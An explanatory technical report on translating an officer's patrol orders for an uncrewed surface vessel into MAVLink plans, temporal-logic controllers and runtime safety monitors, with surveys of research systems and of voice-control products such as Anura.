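MAVLink is at the other end of the stack. Its messages connect a ground station to autopilots such as ArduPilot and PX4, and its list of vehicle types includes surface boats. According to MAVLink's *Mission (Plan) Protocol*, a vehicle stores three separate plans: a mission, which it carries out in order; a geofence; and a set of rally points, which are safe places to go. Each item in a plan is a command number with up to seven numerical parameters. The patrol order might compile to this, with the prefix of each command name left out:

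```
Mission plan
  0        DO_CHANGE_SPEED                        6.2 m/s (12 knots)
  1-160    NAV_WAYPOINT                           four per search cell
  161      NAV_WAYPOINT                           home berth

Geofence plan
  0-3      NAV_FENCE_POLYGON_VERTEX_EXCLUSION     corners of the fishing zone

Rally plan
  0        NAV_RALLY_POINT                        home berth
```

The order "Search the strait" becomes a list of waypoints, and "Stay out of the fishing zone" becomes a polygon with four corners. The entry for each corner contains its latitude, its longitude and the polygon's total number of corners. The protocol multiplies degrees by ten million to keep their precision, so the autopilot receives a latitude of 55.9 degrees as the whole number 559,000,000.

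MAVLink can express "Be home before dark" only indirectly. It has mission items that make a vehicle wait, either at a place or before its next command, but none that requires it to arrive by a certain time, so the route planner has to build the deadline into the route. If the whole patrol is 75 nautical miles long, a boat that leaves at 13:00 and makes 12 knots will be home at 19:15, 45 minutes before dark. If engine trouble limits it to 10 knots, it will not be home until 20:30. The autopilot will still continue through the remaining search cells, because no item in the mission list sets a deadline.

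"Report any landing craft" has no standard item. MAVLink's common set of 166 commands can start a video recording or stop camera tracking, but it has no command to report objects of a given class. It does include fifteen commands that manufacturers may define. One manufacturer could make the first of these mean "report this class", with 3 for landing craft. Another manufacturer's autopilot might handle the same item differently, and a general-purpose checker could confirm only that 3 is a number. The restriction to eight tested classes would then depend on documentation and private code. A more likely design keeps the reporting rule in the detector's software, outside the plan.

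"Engage nothing until I confirm it" has no standard item either, although two commands look related. One requests permission from an outside authority to "arm" the vehicle, which in MAVLink means enabling its motors. An approval may last for a set number of seconds. The other deploys a payload at a given position. It has parameters for the direction of approach, speed and height, but none for a target class, a particular contact or an officer's confirmation. In one of its modes, deployment begins immediately.

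The plan above satisfies the officer's last clause only because it contains no command to release anything. It would not stop another program from sending such a command later. Preventing that requires separate weapon-control software that blocks firing unless it has received a confirmation for the contact in question, so the translator must send the rule to that software and the route to the autopilot.

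### How a proved constraint can disappear

Even if a model checker has proved that the planned route never enters the fishing zone (G ¬zone), the boat could still enter it without a fault in the proof or the autopilot. The waypoints record the route but not the requirement to avoid the zone.

The protocol lets an operator change the current mission item, after which the vehicle continues to the new item "on the shortest path". If the operator skips from cell 12 to cell 20 and the fishing zone lies between them, the boat crosses the zone because it has skipped the waypoints that led around it. The automatic return mode poses a similar problem. MAVLink allows the vehicle to return by a direct path, the mission path or its own track, depending on the vehicle and its settings, and a proof about the mission path doesn't cover the direct one.

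The geofence is meant to catch such cases, but the ground station uploads it separately, after the mission. If the fence upload fails, the boat keeps its previous fence and could set out with today's waypoints but a fence based on yesterday's fishing zone. An autopilot can also accept waypoints without supporting fences, and the protocol's first version carries only mission plans. Even with the right fence loaded, the boat's response at the boundary depends on the autopilot's settings, which are not part of the plan.

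Ground software can guard against the failed upload by checking plan identifiers. A vehicle that supports this feature returns an identifier when it accepts a plan, then regularly broadcasts the identifiers of all three plans it holds. The ground station can block the mission from starting unless the fence's identifier matches the one returned at upload. An identifier of zero means either that the vehicle has no fence or that it can't detect changes to its plans, so the safer choice is not to start the mission.

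A stronger check is to download the finished plans from the vehicle and test them against the original formula. Software can confirm that every leg avoids the polygon, that every search cell has its waypoints, and that the total distance allows a return by 20:00 at the expected speed. It has to repeat the test after any change to the plans, including a skipped item. The test works well for geography but can't confirm the rules on reporting and engagement, because they aren't in the plans. Engineers therefore have to record which program enforces each clause of the order and test that program separately.

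*Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning* (Caissutti, Marinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-layer system for inspecting ships' hulls with underwater vehicles. A Llama-based language model turns typed goals such as "report anomalies near the stern" into structured tasks. A behaviour tree is meant to manage the mission, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning steers a follower vehicle to keep it in formation with a joystick-controlled leader.

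The training reward subtracts points when the follower comes too close to the hull, the leader or another obstacle, and adds points for holding formation and keeping the inspection point in view. A formula such as "always stay two metres from the hull" forbids any breach, whereas a penalty only lowers the score, so training may produce a policy that risks a breach to score better on the other goals. Proving that the behaviour tree satisfies the rule would not prove that the lower-level policy does.

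The tests were also preliminary. The behaviour-tree layer wasn't finished, so Caissutti and colleagues set up the mission phases by hand. They tested the language model in simulation. In a lake trial, one real vehicle operated alongside a simulated second vehicle and a virtual hull, with ideal sensor readings and no model of the acoustic channel. They reported trajectories but didn't count near-collisions. The system shows that engineers can assemble such layers, but not yet that the layers preserve a constraint from one to the next.

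### Calling plays

Designers restricted what operators could order long before language models could translate those orders. In the early 2000s, Christopher Miller and colleagues at SIFT, a US research company, developed Playbook, named after the set moves of American football. An operator calls a play by name, and a planner works out the details from a library that breaks each play into smaller tasks. The operator can leave those details to the planner or fix some of them, for instance by choosing the vehicle or ruling out an area.

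For the patrol boat, a "search" play might have slots for the area, the forbidden zones, the classes to report and the latest return time. Because engineers write the play in advance, they can decide once which program enforces each slot and test the whole chain from the menu to the rudder. They can't test a translator that combines commands freely as thoroughly, because no one can test every combination. But with plays, the operator can't order anything the library lacks. The same idea seems to appear in the Pentagon's orchestrator contest, which AI Spectrum India reported includes "platform playbooks".

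In the 2010s, the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed the approach further in IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies), a project with Army and Navy researchers. In simulated base-defence missions, one operator directed about a dozen air, ground and surface vehicles by calling plays with a mouse, touch screen or voice. The software proposed vehicles and routes, which the operator could accept or change. If the speech recogniser misunderstood the operator, the operator could see the wrong play on the screen and pick another by hand.

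Other projects let operators speak more freely. Strachan describes the US Army's Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface, which holds a conversation with a soldier and uses statistical classifiers to infer what the soldier intends. The classifiers can return only the intents their designers defined, however the soldier phrases the order. Word2Wave (University of Florida) and OceanChat (Georgia Tech and the University of Notre Dame) use language models to convert instructions into mission plans for underwater vehicles.

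### Anura and a Russian system

Anura, from Primordial Labs in Connecticut, is the most widely reported commercial product of this kind in the United States. Defense News' *Voice controlled drones a military game changer, Primordial Labs says* (2025) covered a demonstration in which a former Marine told a small drone to climb 125 feet and move 50 metres north of a soccer goal. Lee Ritholtz, the company's chief executive, said Anura works out the speaker's intent, breaks it into a sequence of instructions, monitors their progress and can change them during the mission. He also said it runs locally and uses no large language models.

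If that is accurate, Anura does the translator's job with a different kind of software, and also manages the mission by monitoring and changing instructions. Ritholtz called its autonomy "a wrap around other people's autonomy", which suggests it sits above each vehicle's own planner and autopilot.

Public accounts of how Anura interprets speech don't fully agree. An undated FlightGlobal article says operators use "pre-set vocal cues", such as "team search Point Alpha". Ritholtz told Defense News that systems based on memorised phrases were "doomed to fail" and that Anura accepts many wordings of the same order. The product may have changed between the two accounts, or FlightGlobal may have simplified its description. In Centrum.cz's *Řekneš a tank poslechne*, a Czech article relaying a Breaking Defense interview, the company's founder says Anura generates no text and only matches speech to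 an intent, which it converts into an action. This description resembles a classifier with a closed list of outputs, but the company doesn't appear to have published the list.

Anura grounds references in call signs and the shared tactical map. UAS Vision's *Startup Figures the Best Way to Control Drones is Talking to Them* gives the example of telling a drone to look at a tank that has just appeared on the map. This keeps references up to date without a new vocabulary for each mission. Any mistakes on the map also carry over into the orders. If someone has marked a ferry as a landing craft, an order about "the landing craft" will direct the drone to the ferry.

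The US Army has tried Anura on a fairly large scale. Defense News reported that the company would supply at least 8,000 licences in 2025 to units that test new equipment. Roaten's *US Army to test UAS, UGV voice control through experimental units* describes plans to connect Anura to three types of small drone in the 10th Mountain and 3rd Infantry Divisions. However, no published figure shows how often Anura misunderstands an order. FlightGlobal quotes a director as saying that the company trained Anura for background noise and tested it in "cluttered environments", but gives no results.

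In October 2026, General Dynamics Land Systems, which makes the Abrams tank, and Primordial Labs announced an agreement to bring Anura to more of its combat vehicles. Their press release says crews will be able to state their "goals, objectives and constraints" and let Anura operate sensors, displays, radios and uncrewed systems. It doesn't explain how a constraint would reach those subsystems or what would happen if one of them couldn't represent it. *GDLS and Primordial Labs partner on natural language vehicle control* (Singsit, 2026) more cautiously describes an agreement to explore the technology, and Centrum.cz reports that no prototype of the Army's next tank or infantry fighting vehicle carries Anura yet.

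The companies have kept fire control out of the system, according to Centrum.cz. They argue that engineers can readily verify and certify voice control of radios, sensors, displays and drones, but not of weapons. For the vehicle's own gun, this exclusion would be a stronger safeguard than a translated rule requiring confirmation, because no wording of an order could produce a command to fire. Its effect on drones is less clear. One of the company's Army contracts, which ran until July 2026, covered voice control of "launched effects", small drones that vehicles release, according to Centrum.cz. Some of these drones carry warheads, and sending one towards a target could matter as much as firing the gun.

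Centrum.cz also mentions a demonstration, first reported by Axios, in which Anura sounded an alert instead of carrying out an unintelligible command. That is the right response to speech Anura can't interpret, but it doesn't protect against Anura mishearing a clear order. The company also hasn't disclosed any defence against false voice commands, which researchers have injected into other speech systems with ultrasound and light.

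A Russian system announced the same month takes orders by voice or text for groups of air and ground vehicles. Life.ru's *Сказал — передал команду* (2026) attributes it to an unnamed company at the Ushkuynik research and production centre. According to a company representative, the operator enters a task in an app, and the software recognises the command, checks it and sends it to a vehicle. The article gives no deployment date, number of vehicles or type of language software. It also doesn't specify what the check covers, which could range from whether the command exists to whether the vehicle can carry it out safely.

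## How is a controller built from a temporal-logic mission?

Controller synthesis starts from the formula alone and constructs a controller that satisfies it, whereas model checking tests an existing plan. In *Synthesis for Robots*, Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018) describe the outcome as either a controller or a proof that the task cannot be done.

### A plan on a map of four regions

Suppose the patrol boat's chart has four regions: the base, the open sea, the strait and the fishing zone. From the base the boat can reach only the open sea, but it can move freely among the other three regions. It can also stay where it is. The order is "search the strait, then return, never enter the fishing zone", and entering the strait counts as searching it. In LTL the order is F (strait ∧ F base) ∧ G ¬zone.

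The software first converts the formula into an automaton, which reads a trace one region at a time and keeps track only of what matters to the formula. This one needs four states. Each row below gives the next state for every region the boat might enter:

| Current state | Base | Open sea | Strait | Fishing zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To search | To search | To search | To return | Broken |
| To return | Done | To return | To return | Broken |
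| Done | Done | Done | Done | Broken |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The next step combines the automaton with the map. Each combined state pairs a region with an automaton state, so there are at most 4 × 4 = 16. The boat can reach only 11 of them from its starting point. It can never be in the strait with the search still to do, for example, because entering the strait completes the search. Four of the 11 are "broken" states, which leaves seven that a plan can use. An ordinary graph search then finds a path to "done":

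```
(base, to search) → (open sea, to search) → (strait, to return) → (open sea, to return) → (base, done)
```

Standard LTL traces never end, so the plan also has to cover what the boat does after it reaches its berth. Here it stays there, repeating the last state forever. Tumova and colleagues call such a plan a lasso, meaning a finite path followed by a loop through an accepting state. A satisfying run must visit an accepting state infinitely often. If the combined graph contains no lasso, no plan satisfies the formula on that map. That would happen here if shallow water closed the direct passage from the open sea to the strait, because the only remaining route crosses the fishing zone.

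In general, the automaton's size is exponential in the length of the formula, although Tumova and colleagues note that it is usually much smaller in practice. The earlier version of the order, with forty search cells, produces a very large automaton because it has to record which cells the boat has visited, and forty cells have 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. An engineer would probably leave the sweep to a route planner and represent it in the formula by a single proposition, "strait searched".

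### When the forbidden zone moves

Now suppose the forbidden zone is wherever the fishing fleet is, and the fleet can be either on its usual ground or in the open sea. In each round the fleet moves first, and the patrol boat responds after seeing where it went. Adding the fleet's position doubles the number of combined states to at most 32.

A fixed path is no longer enough, so the boat needs a strategy that gives its next move in every situation and satisfies the formula whatever the fleet does. Finding such a strategy is called reactive synthesis and amounts to solving a game. *Research Vision* (2025) applies the method to pursuit, using a game in which the environment sets its propositions each turn and the system responds by setting its own. An order is realisable if the system has a winning strategy.

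The solver works backwards from the completed mission. If the boat is in the open sea with its search done, it can move to the base on its next turn wherever the fleet goes, so that state is winning. The solver then stops, because a fleet that stays in the open sea prevents a boat in the strait from getting home and a boat at the base from getting out. The starting state is therefore not winning, and the order is unrealisable. The order is still satisfiable, because the boat could finish its patrol if the fleet stayed on its usual ground.

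The model assumes that vessels move in rounds, so the patrol boat has one move to leave after the fleet arrives in the open sea. Real vessels move simultaneously, and the guarantee is therefore meaningful only if the boat detects the fleet early enough to leave the region before the fleet arrives.

*Temporal logic control for an autonomous quadrotor in a nondeterministic environment* addresses a similar problem, in which the properties of regions change unpredictably during a surveillance mission over a city-like area. Its software computes a policy that satisfies the mission whichever of the modeled changes occur, and low-level controllers fly the quadrotor from region to region.

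### How the software reports an impossible order

*Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, by Lignos, Raman and colleagues, adds explanations of such failures to LTLMoP, an open-source toolkit that turns restricted English or logic into robot controllers. The system distinguishes orders that are impossible in every environment from orders that some environment could block. It also distinguishes deadlock, where the robot runs out of legal moves, from livelock, where it can obey the rules forever without reaching a goal. The patrol boat has a livelock because it can obey every rule by never leaving the base.

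The system then looks for a minimal core, the smallest set of rules that conflicts with the goal. One method removes the rules one at a time and tests the order again. If the task becomes achievable, the rule belongs in the explanation. For the patrol boat, removing "stay out of the fishing zone" makes the search achievable, while removing "engage nothing until I confirm it" makes no difference. A report in the system's style would read:

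```
The goal that cannot be guaranteed:      "Search the strait."
The statement that causes the problem:   "Stay out of the fishing zone."
```

The system built by Lignos and colleagues can quote the user's words because its translator, which predates large language models, records which phrase produced each part of the formula. A language model that writes the whole formula in one step leaves no such record. For unrealisable orders, the system also offers a game in which the user plays the robot and the software plays a hostile environment. In the patrol boat example, the fleet would block the officer's every attempt to take the boat out.

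The officer must then either assume more about the fleet or relax the order. If the officer assumes that the fleet clears the open sea again and again, the boat can wait at the base, cross when the way is clear, and do the same on the way back. But this assumption sets no time limit. The fleet could let the boat into the strait at noon and keep it there until midnight. An order to be home before dark therefore needs a stronger assumption, such as that the fleet clears the open sea at least once an hour. The officer could instead relax the order by permitting a crossing at the edge of the fleet, or by cancelling the search if the way is still blocked at 16:00.

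Software can also choose which demands to drop. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) describes a method for finite missions that satisfies as many demands as it can guarantee. Applied to the patrol boat, it might keep the boat at its berth all day. The boat would then meet four of the five demands, because it would avoid the fishing fleet, report anything it saw from the quay, be home before dark and engage nothing, but it would not carry out a useful patrol. Other versions of the method use the environment's observed behaviour instead of always assuming the worst, so the boat could take advantage if the fleet moved away.

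### The cost of synthesis and the GR(1) fragment

Dathathri (2017) recounts in *Decomposing GR(1) Games with Singleton Liveness Guarantees for Efficient Synthesis* that reactive synthesis for full LTL takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For example, the function 2^(2ⁿ) is 256 for n = 3, about 4.3 billion for n = 5 and about 18 quintillion for n = 6. Although this growth is the worst case, it led researchers to look for a part of LTL that is easier to solve.

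The most widely used is generalised reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). A GR(1) specification has two halves, assumptions about the environment and guarantees for the system. Each half can contain conditions on the start, rules that always hold, and conditions that must become true again and again. The patrol order fits as follows:

```
Assumptions about the fleet
  At the start:      it is on its usual ground
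  Always:            it is on its usual ground or in the open sea
  Again and again:   it is clear of the open sea

Guarantees for the boat
  At the start:      it is at the base, and "searched" is false
  Always:            it moves only between neighbouring regions
                     it is never in the same region as the fleet
                     "searched" turns true in the strait and stays true
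  Again and again:   "searched" is true and the boat is at the base
```

The specification needs the flag "searched" because GR(1) cannot directly express "first this, then that". Lignos and colleagues likewise translate "go to the hallway" into a flag that records whether the robot has visited the hallway.

*A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) gives the running time of the standard GR(1) algorithm as O(nm|Σ|²), where n is the number of again-and-again assumptions, m is the number of again-and-again goals, and |Σ| is the number of combinations of values the variables can take. The patrol has one such assumption and one such goal, and 4 boat positions × 2 fleet positions × 2 flag values make 16 combinations, so the bound is 1 × 1 × 16² = 256 steps, ignoring constant factors. The bound is polynomial in the number of states, but state explosion still applies because each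 new yes-or-no variable doubles |Σ| and quadruples the bound.

GR(1) can express most of the common specification patterns but not all of LTL, according to *Spectra* (2019). The original patrol order includes a formula that GR(1) can't express directly, F G home, which means that the boat eventually comes home and stays there. The again-and-again goal above is not a substitute, because it would let the boat sail in and out of its berth forever. An engineer can instead add a flag called "moored" that the controller may raise but never lower, and require the boat to be at home whenever the flag is up. This adds a variable and is slightly stricter than the original, because the controller has to commit to a final return.

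GR(1) rules can also refer only to the current step and the next one, so longer sequences need more flags. Like the rest of LTL, GR(1) has no clock. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the tool slugs, rules about how the environment moves cannot depend on the system's simultaneous next move.

### Controllers that win by breaking the assumptions

An implication joins the two halves of the specification, so the specification is true whenever its first half, the assumptions, is false. A controller can therefore satisfy it by making the assumptions fail.

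Suppose an engineer adds the reasonable rule that fishing boats never enter a region where the patrol boat is. The patrol boat searches the strait, the fleet moves into the open sea, and the patrol boat then enters the empty fishing ground. The fleet has nowhere to go, so it stays in the open sea. This violates the assumption that the fleet eventually clears the open sea, so the controller technically satisfies the specification even though the patrol boat never goes home. A solver that checks only the formula does not rule out this strategy.

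How much protection remains after an assumption fails depends on the tool. Under the definition in *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013), a controller is free of all restrictions once the environment breaks its assumptions. Slugs is stricter, because the controller must still obey its "always" rules if only an again-and-again assumption fails. The patrol boat would therefore stay clear of the fleet even while it failed to return.

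Engineers can test for this flaw by replacing the system's guarantees with an impossible goal. If the controller can still win, it must be forcing the environment to break an assumption. Conner and colleagues run this test before synthesis as a warning. After synthesis, they audit the strategy for deadlocks and for loops from which the robot can no longer reach its goal, and they refuse to build a controller if the audit confirms either.

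Researchers compared ways of writing specifications in six comparisons, using a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated warehouse-style robot and a quadcopter, with two versions of some tasks. The main difficulty was specifying retries after an action fails. Only one formulation produced usable controllers in all six comparisons, however they encoded the robot's actions. Another, which relied on a fairness assumption about retries, sometimes produced strategies that were formally correct but looped without making progress. A translator can therefore output a realisable formula that matches what the officer meant and still not produce a usable mission.

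### From regions to continuous motion

A strategy may say "go from the open sea to the strait", but the boat moves through continuous water with a limited turning rate. One way to plan such motion is to turn an STL formula into an optimisation problem. For the clause "come within 500 metres of the centre of this cell at some time", let μₜ be 500 minus the boat's distance in metres at minute t. Let δₜ be a variable that must be 0 or 1, and let M be a very large constant. The robustness ρ of the clause then obeys these constraints, which Tumova and colleagues give in general form:

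```
ρ ≥ μₜ                   for every minute t
ρ ≤ μₜ + M(1 − δₜ)       for every minute t
δ₀ + δ₁ + ... ≥ 1
```

The last line makes the solver pick at least one minute with δₜ = 1. Where δₜ = 1, the second line reduces to ρ ≤ μₜ, and at all other minutes M is large enough that the line has no effect. Together with the first line, this makes ρ equal the largest value of μₜ. For the earlier distances of 900, 700, 450, 600 and 800 metres, the solver picks the third reading and gets the same robustness as before, 50. With equations for the boat's motion added as constraints, it can then search for a route that makes ρ as large as possible, or for any route on which ρ isn't negative.

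In this mixed-integer program, forty cells and 421 one-minute readings require 16,840 yes-or-no variables. Keeping the boat out of a four-sided fishing zone for 481 readings adds 1,924 more, one per side per reading, because the boat must be beyond at least one side at each reading. Solvers can discard large groups of choices at once and can find the best route if the motion and conditions are linear or convex, but in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables. An alternative method replaces "largest" and "smallest" with smooth approximations. It works better for complicated vehicles, but it can miss a valid route and often needs a good first guess.

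Both methods check the boat's position only at sampled moments, so they need a margin to keep it out of the zone between samples. At 12 knots the boat covers 370 metres in the minute between samples, so it is never more than 185 metres from a sampled position. If every sampled position is at least 200 metres outside the zone, the boat cannot enter it in between.

A control barrier function works during the mission instead, correcting the boat's commands from moment to moment. The engineer defines a function h(x) of the boat's state x that is zero or positive when the boat is safe, such as its distance from the fishing zone minus 200 metres. Every command u must then satisfy

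∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here f(x) describes how the state changes by itself, g(x)u is the effect of the rudder and throttle, and the left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The safety margin h may shrink, but the maximum rate falls as h approaches zero, and at zero it may not shrink at all.

With α(h) = 0.02h per second, a boat approaching the zone at 6.2 metres a second is unrestricted until its margin falls to 310 metres. At 100 metres, it may approach at no more than 2 metres a second. Software usually enforces the inequality by choosing the permitted command closest to the one the ordinary autopilot issued. If the boat starts in the safe set and a permitted command always exists, it stays in that set, which satisfies the requirement "always outside the zone".

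A barrier that changes with time can also enforce a deadline. For example, the permitted distance from home might shrink to 50 metres by 20:00. However, a permitted command may not exist. A boat with a slow rudder can reach a position from which no steering keeps it out of the fishing zone, and Tumova and colleagues describe finding valid barriers for vehicles with limited controls as an open problem. Making the progress a mission requires can also conflict with safety, for example when the zone lies between the boat and its berth. Rules that offer a choice are also difficult to handle, because the standard method needs smooth functions.

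### What the guarantee says

For all these methods the guarantee is conditional. *If the environment and the vehicle behave as the model assumes, and if each proposition is true when the software reports it true and false when it reports it false, then the mission satisfies the formula.*

Lignos and colleagues express the first condition by guaranteeing their controllers only in "admissible" environments. For the patrol boat, an environment in which the fleet enters the strait is not admissible, because the model allows the fleet only two positions. The guarantee does not include a probability that the fleet will keep to those positions. Separate software has to detect any departure from them during the mission, and synthesis assumes that its reports are correct.

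### Uncrewed vehicles and published timings

Work on drone missions at the US Air Force Research Laboratory shows that planning times are sensitive to the choice of solver. Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu (2014), in *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, used a standard model checker as a planner. They gave it the negation of the mission, in effect the claim that no plan can complete it, and the checker's counterexample was a plan that did.

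In one test, four drones had to reach the same point at the same moment from different directions, while certain pairs had to stay apart throughout. The checker could either represent sets of states in compact diagrams or use a satisfiability solver, which looks for a set of values that fits all the constraints.

| Pairs that had to stay apart | Diagrams, 4×4 grid (s) | Diagrams, 5×5 grid (s) | Solver, 4×4 grid (s) | Solver, 5×5 grid (s) |
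|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 51 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 492 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

Without the rule that drones stay apart, the diagrams were faster and the solver slowed sharply as the number of drones grew. A small change to an order could therefore turn a quick answer into a wait of several minutes. A third method, which looked for the shortest plan, worked in reasonable time only for fairly short formulas. Humphrey and colleagues report that operators reject both slow software and poor plans. Their model ignored acceleration and had no opponent, so these times are for planning rather than the harder problem of playing against one.

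Lignos and colleagues tested LTLMoP and its natural-language front end with fourteen participants, who directed a simulated robot through a building to find and defuse bombs. All of them completed the task. The system understood 526 of 559 commands, or 94.1%, and built and ran a controller for each. That figure excludes 69 other commands, including some that the robot couldn't perform. The researchers also judged understanding from the system's own response, so a command that it misread without reporting a problem would have counted as a success. When a participant typed "If there is a bomb, defuse it", the system replied that it didn't understand the word "it".

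More recent work has put synthesised controllers on real vehicles, mostly in small spaces. Conner and colleagues flew their quadcopter indoors using controllers built with both of their encodings. *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes a drone in an area of 4 by 8 metres, which the software divided into 27 by 14 squares. The drone's onboard computer turned six STL rules into a behaviour tree before take-off. Between the 55th and 75th seconds, one rule closed part of the area, and the drone stayed out. A later disturbance pushed the drone away from a valve where it had to hover for ten seconds, and the tree brought it back in time to meet the deadline.

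*Symbolic Control for Autonomous Docking of Marine Surface Vessels* (2025) describes the nearest published case to the patrol boat. Its controller divides the vessel's possible states and commands into finite sets, synthesises a list of safe commands for each state and picks the best one. A conventional velocity controller then carries out that command. The researchers tested the system on a real vessel, but docking is a short manoeuvre that needs none of the memory or reactions a day's patrol requires.

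Researchers split the problem to keep the computation manageable when there are many vehicles. *Scalable Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Coordination under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Liu, Majcherczyk and Pecora, 2025) first uses an ordinary planner to produce several paths for each robot. A mixed-integer program then chooses among the paths and sets each robot's progress along its path so that the team satisfies the formula. The method handles large teams in simulation, but it can miss a solution that needs a path the planner didn't produce.

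The method in *Adaptive Bi-Level Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Learning under Uncertainty* (2025) assigned tasks with time windows to 48 simulated robots in less than 0.4 seconds on average. Each robot then carries out its task without communicating with the others, and the software learns how likely each robot is to succeed, so the result is probabilistic. *HULK* (Luo, Li and Guo, 2026) addresses large mixed fleets that receive new temporal-logic missions while already at work. Its software assigns only the next few tasks to sub-teams, which work out the details when they arrive and can see, for instance, how many people need rescuing. An officer could therefore add orders during an operation without waiting for the software to replan the whole fleet's work.

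## What stops the vehicle when the plan's assumptions fail?

A synthesised controller's guarantee holds only while its assumptions are true, so the boat needs separate software to check them at sea. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) proposes monitors for uncrewed aircraft that check assumptions about the environment as well as limits on altitude, speed and location. Runtime assurance pairs such a monitor with a simple, trusted backup controller that takes over when the vehicle is about to break a safety rule.

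### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design, Simplex, dates from the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It has a primary controller, a backup controller, a monitor and a switch. The primary controller does the ordinary work and may be too complex to verify. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out that the monitor doesn't depend on how the primary controller works. Engineers can therefore replace the primary controller, even with a neural network, without verifying the rest again.

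The monitor has to act early. A boat ten metres outside the fishing zone at full speed has broken no rule, but nothing can now keep it out. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that satisfies the rule at this moment, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which the backup can keep satisfying it indefinitely. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule, which in slightly simplified notation is:

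```
u_act = u_des   if φ(x, u_des) is in the safe set
u_act = u_b     otherwise
```

Here u_des is the primary controller's command, u_b is the backup's, and u_act is the command that reaches the rudder and throttle. φ(x, u_des) is the state the software predicts one step ahead if the boat executes u_des.

Suppose the boat is heading straight for the fishing zone at 12 knots, or 6.2 m/s. The monitor runs once a second, and the backup puts the engines astern, which slows the boat at 0.1 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 6.2²/(2 × 0.1), or about 192 metres.

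| Distance to the zone now (m) | Predicted distance in one second (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Command that reaches the boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 206.2 | 200.0 | 192.2 | Primary controller's |
| 200.0 | 193.8 | 192.2 | Primary controller's |
| 193.8 | 187.6 | 192.2 | Backup's |

The backup starts braking at 193.8 metres and stops the boat 1.6 metres short of the zone. At 20 knots the stopping distance would be 530 metres. At the original speed, if a following wind cut the deceleration to 0.08 m/s², the boat would need 240 metres to stop and would end up 46 metres inside the zone. Engineers therefore have to plan for the weakest braking they consider plausible, which keeps the boat farther from the zone even in normal conditions.

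A stopped boat also drifts. A current of half a knot would carry it 926 metres in an hour, so the backup must hold position after braking or follow a small circuit. Hobbs and colleagues describe a safe loiter circle as the equivalent for fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop.

The stopping-distance formula defines the safe set in advance. For a more complicated vehicle, the software can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends somewhere safe. This works better with a moving fishing fleet, but the predictions become less accurate further into the future.

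Simplex restricts the primary controller to the region where engineers have certified the backup. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) enlarges that region by switching among several backups. Another problem is chatter, in which the boat brakes at the edge of the region, regains throttle, accelerates and brakes again. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with Simplex and recommend filters based on barrier functions as a smoother alternative, whereas Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a drawback of filters. In a Simplex system, a latch reduces chatter by keeping the backup in control until the boat has moved, say, another 100 metres from the edge.

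### Which clauses can a monitor enforce?

A boat violates "never enter the fishing zone" at a definite moment, so a monitor can predict the violation and a backup can prevent it. A monitor can't detect a violation of "eventually report", because the boat could still report later, however long it has been silent. If the order includes a deadline, the monitor can detect a missed report, though the backup may still be unable to prevent it.

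| Clause | When the boat breaks it | What a backup can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the fishing zone | On entry | Stop or turn away |
| Engage nothing until I confirm | On engaging without confirmation | Block the command |
| Be home before dark | At 20:00 | Turn for home in time |
| Report within five minutes | Five minutes after the sighting | Send the report, if the radio works |
| Report eventually | At no definite moment | Nothing, because no moment triggers it |
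| Search the strait by 20:00 | At 20:00, if cells remain | Very little, because a simple backup can't search |

The latest time the boat can turn back depends on its speed and its distance from home. If it is 30 nautical miles away, travels at 12 knots and has to be home by 20:00, it must turn back by 17:30. If engine trouble limits it to 10 knots, it must turn back by 17:00. If the trouble starts at 17:10, that time has already passed, and the monitor can only report that the boat will be late. The monitor would still provide a return deadline, which the MAVLink plan lacks.

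Runtime assurance has mostly dealt with immediate dangers such as collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to high-level commands, checking whether the vehicle could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget after each command. For the patrol boat, the budget would be fuel and daylight.

The hold on engagement is the easiest clause to enforce, because withholding a firing command takes effect at once and needs no stopping distance, as long as every firing command passes through the monitor.

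### Monitoring tools and the ASTM practice

In Copilot, a monitoring language that NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers, an engineer writes conditions on streams of sensor readings. A compiler turns these conditions into a C program, which runs at regular intervals and calls a chosen function, such as "take_over", whenever a condition is true. A condition can depend only on a limited stretch of past readings, so an engineer could write "no report in the five minutes since the sighting" but not "no report ever".

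Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, built a verifier to prove that the C program gives the same results as the original conditions. It exposed several bugs in Copilot, including one in which the C code gave the sign of zero as 1. The team also used it on monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The proof doesn't show that the engineer chose the right conditions. It also assumes that the function the monitor calls is free of memory errors, so engineers have to verify the boat's "take_over" routine separately.

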